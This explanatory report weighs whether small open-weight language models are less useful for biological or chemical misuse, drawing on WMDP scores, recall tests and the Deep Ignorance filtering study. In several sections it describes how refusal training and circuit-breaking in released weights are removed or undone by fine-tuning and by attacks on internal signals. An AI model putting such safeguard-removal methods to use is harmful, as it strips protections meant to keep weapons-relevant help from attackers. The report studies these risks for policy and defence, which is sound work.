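# Domain knowledge and misuse risk in small open-weight AI models

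## Why might a small model be less useful for misuse?

Small open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run on a single computer, store far fewer facts than the largest systems. Many people infer that they would be little help to someone trying to misuse expert knowledge, for instance to make a biological or chemical weapon. This inference is plausible but incomplete, because a user can supply facts the model lacks, and a lack of facts may not be what stops an attacker.

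### What a model holds and what a user can add

A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Each number has a slight effect on the predictions, which depend on all of them together. Training adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, and whatever the model has learned by the end is stored in them.

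An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and modify. Its developer has no more control over a downloaded copy than a streaming service has over a film file on a home computer. The developer cannot see who uses the copy, cut off access or withdraw it, and whoever has the copy can change it and pass it on. In *Beyond the Binary*, a policy study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warned against treating all open-weight models as one group. Among the ten most-downloaded open text models, some were about 400 times larger than others.

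There is no agreed line between small and large models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, put it at 30 billion parameters. From here on, "small" means up to about 35 billion parameters in total, which includes models that fit on one workstation graphics card. Whether a model fits depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up 17.5, usually with some loss of quality. Laptops and phones can currently run models with only a few billion parameters, according to *HARISSA* (2026), a study of language models that run entirely on the user's own device.

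Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights alone, such as the boiling point of water. A small model has less room for this knowledge and tends to retain common facts better than rare ones. *HARISSA* cites earlier research in which the questions small models got wrong were complex ones that needed either specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The two weaknesses often occur together. A user might make up for the lack of knowledge by supplying facts, but this would not fix the weak reasoning.

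There are two common ways to supply the facts a small model lacks. Retrieval means finding documents, either through a web search or in a collection on the user's disk, and placing them in the model's input. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of data, which changes its weights so that it can use what it learned without looking it up.

### Why refusals count for little

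Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Companies that run models on their own servers also filter questions and answers and watch for abuse. These safeguards offer little protection once a developer releases the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds the weights can leave the filters off, the developer cannot see what the user does, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also change the weights to make the model less likely to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already circulate in versions altered this way.

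Most of those people probably have no harmful aim, and most users never alter a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observes that one capable team can publish an altered copy, which people with no special skill can then download.

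A test of how often the released version refuses therefore provides little evidence about the worst case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of earlier releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when OpenAI was preparing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. The version they studied is not small, at about 120 billion parameters, but the criticism also applies to small models. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. A copy that OpenAI had altered to comply and trained further in biology beat the human experts' score on the same questions. Both changes contributed to the rise, so the gap does not measure the effect of refusals alone, but the zero cannot be read as a sign of ignorance.

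Assessors of open models ask what a model could do if it complied. Tse and colleagues say developers should judge a model by the most that a well-resourced person could extract from its weights, rather than by its behaviour as released. Under this rule, a model's lack of knowledge matters more than its tendency to refuse, because removing refusals cannot bring out a fact the model never learned.

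### Who would choose a small model

Much larger open models are also free to download, so someone with a demanding task may have little reason to choose a small one. Most of the evidence on why people choose small models comes from lawful users. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models themselves. Members wanted to keep code and personal data off other companies' servers, and one did therapy work in which patients' privacy required a local model. They disliked online services that changed without notice and broke their work. Some wanted models without content restrictions, for uses such as horror fiction. Cost also mattered. One member calculated that a job of 8 billion tokens (word fragments) cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

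Institutions give similar reasons. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes dental schools and research networks that hold confidential patient notes and cannot afford the hardware for a large model. *MITRA* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists in a collaboration of thousands. The assistant runs a 7.2-billion-parameter model on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, and it searches the collaboration's internal documents without sending unpublished results outside the group's network.

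Privacy, cheap hardware and offline use would also appeal to a person with something to hide. Puri argues that offline models become more attractive to attackers each time a company such as OpenAI closes their accounts. This argument rests more on reasoning than on observation because, as Puri says, the particular models behind real attacks rarely become public. The largest open models demand substantial computing power and technical skill, and Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. People without those resources can still use small models.

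However, Lee and colleagues' forum members complained that local models were difficult to install and gave weaker results than commercial services. One estimated that a home computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to repay its cost. A person who wants more computing power can also rent it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a model's developer can't see what happens on rented machines either, although a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers use. A small model is thus the best option for a fairly narrow group of attackers, who value secrecy or saving money more than quality.

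### Uplift, and risk compared with what

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with only the other resources available. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 16 in 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 6 percentage points. The same model might show no uplift if the comparison group had a good textbook and a tutor, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline.

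The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk the model poses, regardless of what else is available. If a town's library already has ten guides to picking locks, an eleventh adds almost no risk, even though a burglar could learn as much from it as from any of the others. Similarly, a small model can add little risk when stronger open models are already available, even if it could be misused.

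Kapoor and colleagues were the first to set out in full how to assess marginal risk. Under their framework, an assessor identifies the threat and the attacker, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, shows what open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter that addition, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken. However, such a study cannot show by itself that open models have increased the danger.

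Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness of relying on marginal risk. If each release adds a little risk, every release can look acceptable while the total climbs. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss both with other available models and with a fixed threshold.

In biology, a model reaches that threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The definition does not cover helping someone with a doctorate and a laboratory, or helping anyone invent a new threat. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or mainly makes experts more efficient.

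The user's expertise and whether the threat is already known matter especially for small models. Information about a known threat exists in writing somewhere, so a model might relay it from a document without having stored it, but a novice would struggle to notice the model's errors. An expert can correct those errors and supply missing facts, and would use the model for speed or ideas. No document contains the answer for a new threat, so a small model's weaker reasoning may limit it more than its narrower knowledge does.

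### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking that small models pose little risk in expert fields, because they know little, comes to this:

1. Small models know less than large ones in expert fields.
2. Nobody can cheaply restore the missing knowledge.
3. Knowledge is what limits an attacker.

A model helps an attacker only if it supplies something the attacker lacks. A small model is therefore of little use if the attacker lacks knowledge, the model has too little to give, and nobody can easily add more. This conclusion depends on all three conditions. A small model that knows enough can simply answer, and so can one that a user can equip with the missing knowledge in an afternoon. If attackers lack something other than knowledge, measuring the model's knowledge does not settle how useful it would be to them.

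People sometimes conclude that a model is less useful for misuse just because it lacks dangerous knowledge. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), an evaluation of language models for scientific work, used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers chose questions that are harmless in themselves but on which scores should track a dangerous ability. Two science models, Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE, scored lowest, which *SciTrust 2.0* took to suggest "reduced potential for misuse in high-risk domains". In a separate *SciTrust 2.0* test, however, FORGE was among the models most easily induced to comply with harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The reassurance about FORGE therefore rests entirely on its lack of knowledge, and *SciTrust 2.0* does not consider whether that lack would last or whether it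 would matter.

Policy also treats smaller models more lightly, though not always for this reason. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified checks for open models well below the frontier, chiefly because such models add little to what already exists. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation spent on training as a marker of systemic risk, and Puri objects that every model he considered falls below its threshold. The three-premise argument does not cover his examples, which include disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, because a model's lack of knowledge can only limit misuse that requires expertise, and these require hardly any. He estimated that consumer hardware could supply enough computing power for nearly all such campaigns, but acknowledged that the success of models this small was not fully proven.

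The claim that small models know less would be weakened if they matched large models, or human specialists, on tests of expert biology and chemistry. Even a small model that knows less than a large one may know enough for a beginner, which could weaken the argument nearly as much. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether the small model knows enough for the task. The gap also changes over time. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score on general tests fell about tenfold in a year, although he cautions that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

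The claim that small models are less useful for misuse fails if retrieval or fine-tuning can bring one up to the level of a larger model with resources available to an attacker. Casper and colleagues note that a model does not need to know harmful information to provide it. But they add that human specialists search more effectively than laypeople and that the same might be true of models, though they knew of no direct test. An attacker who chooses a small model to stay offline cannot let it search the web, and has to collect documents beforehand or train the model further. Both require some knowledge to judge which texts are useful.

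The claim that knowledge is the limit would be wrong if people who had all the information they wanted still could not do the work. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite say that it is hard to get equipment and controlled materials and to carry out complex procedures. The procedures are hard partly because they require tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

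Whether a small model's limited knowledge makes it less useful for misuse depends on the main obstacle an attacker faces. If that obstacle is getting materials, small and large models may both pose little risk, regardless of how much knowledge they store. If it is planning, persistence or making sense of a stack of papers, a model that stores few facts might still help. Even if limited knowledge does not prevent misuse, poor reasoning or scarce materials could keep the risk low. A single release of a better small model can close a gap in knowledge or reasoning, but controls on materials stay in place whichever model an attacker downloads.

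## How much expert biology and chemistry do small models know?

Small models know less than large ones, and the gap depends on the question. Some now answer four in five questions correctly on a graduate-level science test but fail to recall most obscure facts. This section starts with how much a small model could store, which helps explain the difference.

### How many facts fit in a small model

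Researchers measure stored facts in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If you know only that a university opened in the past 500 years, nine well-chosen questions will identify the year, so storing the year takes about nine bits.

To measure how much knowledge a model can store, researchers need facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes using a program to invent people and write their biographies from templates. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information besides the name. The researchers train a model on these biographies, calculate how many bits it can reproduce, and divide by its number of parameters.

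*Physics of Language Models* (2024), which also used controlled data, estimated that models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The estimate held even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory, so compressing a model that far need not make it lose any facts. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

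A model can store two bits per parameter under ideal training. How much it stores in practice also depends on how long training lasts and how often each fact comes up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research in which capacity grew with the number of passes through the training data. That research estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. Li also cites a later, higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, who separated memorised text from the general patterns a model learns.

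A model with 4 billion parameters can store at most 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, at 2 bits per parameter. That is enough for the details of about 170 million of the invented people. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 1.8 gigabytes.

One specialist literature is small by comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 24,453 specialist biology papers, about 150 million tokens in total. A token can carry at most as many bits of information as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick it out of the model's vocabulary. That is 18 bits for the 262,000-token vocabulary described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Real text carries far less, because most words are partly predictable and papers in one field repeat each other, so the table shows results for both the 18-bit ceiling and an assumed 1 bit per token. It compares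 the specialist papers with the much broader academic text that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their own models.

| Text | Tokens | Share of an 8-billion-bit capacity at 1 bit per token | Share at 18 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,453 specialist papers | 0.15 billion | 2% | 34% |
| 31 million academic documents | 11.45 billion | 143% | about 2,600% |

These estimates are rough, and a collection of papers does not include everything written in a field. Still, a small model could hold the specialist papers even if every token carried the maximum possible information, while the broad academic text would not fit even at 1 bit per token. Capacity therefore limits how many fields a small model can cover in depth, but does not rule out depth in any one of them.

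However, a general-purpose model will not use a third of its capacity for one specialism. Li points out that the same parameters also have to store grammar, vocabulary and methods of reasoning, and facts about everything else compete for the remaining space. A specialist fact may come up only a few times in training. When a small model lacks such a fact, the fact probably didn't appear often enough in training, given everything else the model had to learn.

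### What the standard biology test measures

The most widely used measure of this kind of knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. Specialists wrote its 1,273 four-choice questions, which cover six areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test measures factual knowledge and not the ability to cause harm, which may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. Tests of laboratory troubleshooting come closer to measuring those skills.

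In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave the test to five models from Meta's Llama 3 family. They recorded which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability, so refusing to answer could not lower a model's score. Scores rose steadily with size, from around 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Results were similar for the chemistry questions and for a second family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

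Corrected for guessing, the smallest Llama model's score is half that of the largest model, which is 400 times larger. Without the correction, it is almost two-thirds. Random guessing yields 25% on a test with four options, so the correction subtracts 25 points from the score and divides the result by the remaining 75. This lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to (55 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 40%. The largest model's corrected score is 80%.

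Even 25% is too low a floor for this test, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% with no knowledge of biology. Measured from that floor, the smallest Llama model's score falls to 17% and the largest's to 72%. The table adds two models of intermediate size, using scores from O'Brien and colleagues. Their procedure may differ slightly from that of Dombrowski and colleagues, so small differences between rows mean little.

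| Model | Parameters | Score as reported | Rescaled from 25% | Rescaled from 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | about 55% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 63.9% | 52% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 72.4% | 63% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | about 85% | 80% | 72% |

The choice of floor matters most for the smallest models. A model with 1 billion parameters looks moderately knowledgeable on the reported score but close to ignorant under the strictest correction, while one with 8 billion still keeps about two-thirds of the large model's score under that correction. The correction from 46% is probably too harsh, because it assumes that a model chooses the longest answer whenever it does not know, and there is no evidence that the Llama models do this. The true figures may lie between the last two columns.

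The answers contain clues besides length. O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four options without the question, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored as well without the questions as the 1-billion-parameter model did with them. It probably had not memorised the test, since its training data reportedly ended before the test came out. But scores on the options alone may partly reflect knowledge of biology rather than clues, because a model can use that knowledge to rule out answers that make no biological sense.

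All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test, without being shown the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and retested several small models on the other 868. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.4% to 64.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 63.9% to 53.7%. In a stricter version, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer separately, without listing the options together, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. On the questions that suited this format, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% and Gemma 3 4B scored 38.1%, 13 points above chance.

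This last format may understate what a model knows, since people too find it easier to recognise the right answer among several than to judge each one alone. But a person who asks a model a real question does not usually supply four candidate answers. Although none of these scores measures how often a small model would produce the right answer unaided, the low scores in the strictest format suggest that ordinary multiple-choice results overstate what small models know.

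Factors other than size also affected the scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model as a baseline for experiments with filtered training data. It scored 52.8% on the full test, 11 points below the smaller Gemma model. They attribute such gaps mainly to commercial developers training on far more text, which fits the evidence that a model needs repetition to store facts.

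### Do models know toxic chemicals especially well?

A test score averages over a whole subject, so a model with a low chemistry score could still be strong on the dangerous parts. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* looked for this pattern in twelve open-weight models by measuring each model's perplexity on the chemical structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so a low value means the text is familiar or easy to guess.

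All twelve models had lower perplexity on the structures of the toxic compounds. The paper calls this an intrinsic bias, suggests that patterns in the training data may have caused it, and warns that it could make models better at tasks involving hazardous materials.

A simpler explanation is that people write more about toxic compounds. Regulators list them, manufacturers publish safety information about them, and toxicologists study them. If models learn best what appears most often in their training data, they would learn these compounds better even if toxicity itself made no difference.

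Li's results on other subjects support this explanation. Li asked 201 models about 1,300 factual questions. For a group of 78 questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated strongly with the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page (0.77, where 1 would be perfect). Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many documents state that fact. None of the questions measured familiarity with toxic compounds, so this evidence is only indirect.

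The audit compared equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic compounds, but people may not have written equally often about each group. A better test would pair each toxic compound with a non-toxic one that appears about as often in training text and has a structure of similar length and complexity. If the difference in perplexity disappeared, frequency and simplicity would explain it, and if it remained, the case for something specific to toxicity would be stronger. Without such a comparison, the audit cannot separate the two explanations, and frequency is the simpler one because it already accounts for what models know in other subjects.

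Frequency would explain the familiarity without making it any less real, but predicting a compound's structure is different from knowing how it behaves or how anyone makes it. Li found a similar gap in what models knew about well-known institutions and places. They gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, because most documents that mention a famous place do not say when it was founded. By the same logic, a model could recognise a compound easily and still lack the less common facts about it.

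The audit defined "toxic" using the international "health hazard" label, which covers long-term harms such as cancer and appears on many ordinary industrial products. Acute poisons carry a different symbol, the skull and crossbones. The result is therefore about hazardous chemicals in general and gives little information about chemical weapons.

### Why science scores rose while recall did not

Small models have improved a lot on some science tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written for people with graduate training. In 2025 Google's largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 42.4%. The smallest model in the next generation, Gemma 4 , scored 43.4% with 5 billion parameters in total, less than a fifth as many. Google DeepMind reports that the larger Gemma 4 models scored 58.6% (8 billion parameters), 78.8%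 (12 billion), 82.3% (26 billion) and 84.3% (31 billion).

These are the developer's own figures, but outside tests of the two largest models gave similar results. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 85.7% for the 31-billion-parameter model and 79.2% for the 26-billion-parameter one. Independent testing makes a reporting error unlikely, but it cannot show whether a developer tuned its models to questions of this type.

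Results on Li's questions suggest that something other than a doubling of scientific knowledge explains the new models' scores, although the product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* labels the test "Scientific knowledge". Li's questions cover facts that nobody could work out, such as the year an institution opened or the research area of a little-known computer scientist. They range from common knowledge to the very obscure, and a model's overall score is its average across seven levels of obscurity. The table compares these scores with GPQA Diamond results, which come from Google for the Gemma models and from Artificial Analysis for the other two.

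| Model | Total parameters | GPQA Diamond | Li's recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 42.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 82.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 84.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 80.6% | 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 76.2% | 56.4% |

The GPQA Diamond score doubled from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, while recall rose by only half a point. The two measures also diverge in the last two rows, where Qwen3.5 9B beat gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond with less than a tenth as many parameters but recalled far fewer facts.

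The likely reason is that methods, unlike isolated facts, can be reused. A model that has learned how to balance a reaction or track a gene through a family tree can apply the method to thousands of problems, and it can use general principles to rule out wrong answers. Better training can therefore fit more of this ability into the same number of parameters. The year a particular museum opened can't be worked out from other facts, so it has to be stored separately, and better reasoning won't recover it if it was missing from training.

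Gemma 4 also has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This was new to the Gemma family, so the comparison with Gemma 3 reflects both a better model and the use of thinking. Thinking helps much less with recall. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking and found an average gain of 2.3 points, with no gain on the most obscure facts.

The pattern extends beyond these few models. Li compared models of equal size released at different times and found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, hardly changed, although only ten models had published results. On Li's own questions, the estimated trend across 100 open-weight models was a rise of about 1.6 points a year, with an uncertainty range from a slight fall to a 4-point rise.

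Individual models can differ from this kind of average. Qwen3.5 35B, which just counts as small, scored 54.8% on Li's questions with thinking on, while the older Llama 3.1 70B, with twice as many parameters, scored 52.2%. Some developers evidently fit more facts into a model of a given size than others do, perhaps because of the training text they choose. Li's questions also leave out specialist biology and chemistry, and a model trained heavily on scientific papers might do better in those subjects than these scores suggest.

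Size still had a large effect on recall. Llama 3.2 1B scored 23.6%, Gemma 3 4B 33.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 39.2%, while the largest open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 77.3% in thinking mode. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. Recall depended on the total number of parameters, including any that a model does not use for a given word. Gemma 4 26B uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters at a time, yet its recall was close to that of the 31-billion-parameter model and well above that of Gemma 3 4B.

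The small models lost the most accuracy on less common facts. Gemma 4 31B answered 99% of questions correctly on the two easiest levels, 68% on the third, 34% on the fourth and 13% on the fifth. Gemma 3 4B scored 79% on the second level but only 26% on the third and 7% on the fourth. If specialist science follows the same pattern, a small model should correctly answer many questions about material in widely used textbooks but few about facts that appear in only a handful of papers.

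Harder expert tests also separate models that score similarly on GPQA Diamond. The 12-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 differ by only 5.5 points on that test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, the smaller version scored 5.2% and the larger 19.5% without a search tool. Li says the strongest models are approaching the top of the scale on the same exam. On MedXpertQA, a test of specialist medical questions with images, Gemma 4 scores ranged from 23.5% for the smallest model to 61.3% for the largest. These tests require both reasoning and knowledge, so the scores cannot show which of the two the smaller models lacked.

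A small model may also give no sign that it doesn't know an answer. Li found that when Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer an obscure question correctly, they gave a wrong answer between 89% and 97% of the time and admitted ignorance the rest of the time.

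## What happens when a small model is trained without hazardous biology?

In *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same size and design, but removed most text on hazardous biology from the training data of some. Because the models differed only in their training data, the study could isolate the effect of missing knowledge. Comparing a small model with a large one cannot do this, because the small model is usually worse at reading and reasoning too. The filtered models knew little about hazardous biology, but they still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer.

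### The same model with different reading

The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a much larger share of academic papers and questions with answers. The researchers replaced the documents the filter removed with other text, so every model trained on the same amount.

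The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms that are common in papers on hazardous biology and rare elsewhere. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small language model trained to recognise the topic then classified the rest as keep or remove. The word search took almost no computation and the second stage had few documents to process, so the whole filter added at most 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

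In a trial on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Some models were trained without any of the flagged documents, which removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. Using the second filtering stage in the final phase reduced the share removed from that phase to 5.0%.

### Telling ignorance from good guessing

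A filtered model that scores above chance may still know some biology, or it may be good at guessing. The model trained on data filtered with the word list alone scored 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio test, but much of its apparent knowledge came from clues in the answer options. It scored 49.1% on the 405 questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and only 34.7% on the remaining 868.

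O'Brien and colleagues therefore relied on the two stricter measures from the previous section. The first uses only the 868 questions without the obvious shortcuts. The second is the fill-in format, in which the model judges each answer separately. This format works only for the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options.

Filtering might also have removed so many exam-style documents that the models could no longer handle multiple-choice tests. To check, the researchers trained one filtered model and the unfiltered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions. The gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

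### What the filtered models lost

In the fill-in format, every filtered model scored within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows the results for each combination of filters. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Fill-in format | General tests |
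|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The multiple-choice results were less clear. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above it, so at least half of the margin over chance remained after filtering. Some of the 868 questions may still have contained clues to their answers, or the filtered models may have learned enough general biology to rule out wrong answers. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

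O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology. Some filtered models appear to have improved, but most of that gain came from one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Without it, the averages for all five models lie within one point of each other. On the general test with the most academic content, the two models whose final training phase was filtered with the word list alone lost 1.7 and 1.8 points, while the two whose final phase was filtered with both stages lost 0.1 and 1.0. Using both stages removed fewer harmless documents in that phase, which seems to have helped.

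### Resistance to further training

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the specialist biology papers described in the previous section, to try to teach them what they had missed. The training went through the collection twice, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens in total. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Earlier attempts to restore this kind of knowledge had run for at most 3,000 steps, and existing safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

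The filtered models resisted the training throughout. This was a demanding test because the collection included papers that were used to write the WMDP-Bio questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic. On the unfiltered model, it lowered scores about as much as filtering did. But the effect quickly wore off when the model was trained further, even on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores. Apparently, circuit-breaking hid knowledge that was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

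Filtering did not perform best in every comparison. An attack that altered the models' internal signals while they answered raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing between options.

They also caution that 10,000 steps is not much training. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and someone who can run it for that long can probably run it for longer. They think good training text would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. Texts that taught dangerous skills might take more expertise to assemble, but nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

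### What a supplied passage restored

Filtering did not offer this protection when the researchers gave the models the information directly. They had a commercial language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 paper abstracts from the specialist collection. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, without the abstracts, and open-book, with them.

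The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered model did. They had lost facts about the subject but could still understand a passage about it. Circuit-breaking, unlike filtering, gave some protection against supplied passages. Models that had undergone it often failed even when the passage contained the answer, because it interfered with their processing of the text. A model with both safeguards therefore resisted either further training or a supplied passage.

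No model resisted further training combined with a supplied passage on the topic, probably because each attack defeated the safeguard that had stopped the other. Further training restored the model's ability to read about the topic, and the passage supplied the facts that filtering had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model, so a model that only repeats the document offers little uplift. This is a fair point about looking up single facts, but it is weaker if the user would not understand the document unaided or if the task involves combining many documents. The open-book test covered neither situation.

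### A failed attempt to teach false facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether adding false information makes a model harder to train for misuse than removing true information alone does. They had a commercial model rewrite the specialist papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They added these texts to the final phase of training for two filtered models.

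The false texts slightly slowed later learning on the multiple-choice test, but there was no convincing evidence that they worked better than filtering alone. The models' scores rose on several measures, which surprised the researchers because a text with the facts removed should not teach any facts.

One suggested explanation is that the rewritten papers made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions. The program had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. If the first explanation is right, even the stricter tests partly measure familiarity with a field's language, and a small rise in score after further training need not mean that a model has learned anything useful.

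### Limits of the experiment

All of these results come from proxy questions, which measure knowledge and not the ability to help someone carry out a project. The models answered one question at a time and could not hold a conversation, interpret images or use software tools.

The models were also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. That model scored only 11 points above chance in the fill-in format, so there was not much knowledge to remove. Longer training, as in commercial models, would also test the filter harder. If the filter misses a constant share of relevant documents, a model trained on ten times as much text will be trained on ten times as many missed documents.

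The passage in the open-book test always contained the answer, so answering did not require finding the right paper, judging whether it was reliable or noticing that something was missing. The test shows that a filtered model can extract an answer from a short text, which is a small part of what a researcher does with the literature.

Filtering may also work only for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with example conversations. Their explanation is that a specialist fact appears in few documents, which a filter can remove, while complying with harmful requests doesn't require any particular fact.

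### Does ignorance from small size work the same way?

Filtering removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest of the model intact, while small size reduces knowledge of every subject and usually also weakens reading and reasoning. The open-book result therefore shows that a lack of facts does not by itself stop a model from using a document, but not that a model with 1 billion parameters can read a technical paper as well as one with 7 billion.

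An effective filter removes common facts about a topic as well as rare ones, along with much of the vocabulary. An ordinary small model has read the same kinds of text as a large one, and the facts it lacks are mostly the rarer ones. In the fill-in format, the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, against 38% for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, and 46% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

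An ordinary small model therefore starts with more of the background needed to understand a supplied paper. It might also learn more quickly from further training than a filtered model, although *Deep Ignorance* did not compare the two directly. The filtered models' resistance to 305 million tokens of training is poor evidence that an ordinary model of the same size would resist it too. The study's encouraging findings apply mainly to models trained on filtered data, while its discouraging findings probably apply more widely.

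Filtering also protects only against misuse of the filtered model. An attacker can instead use an equally capable unfiltered model, as long as one is free to download.

### Later work on filtering

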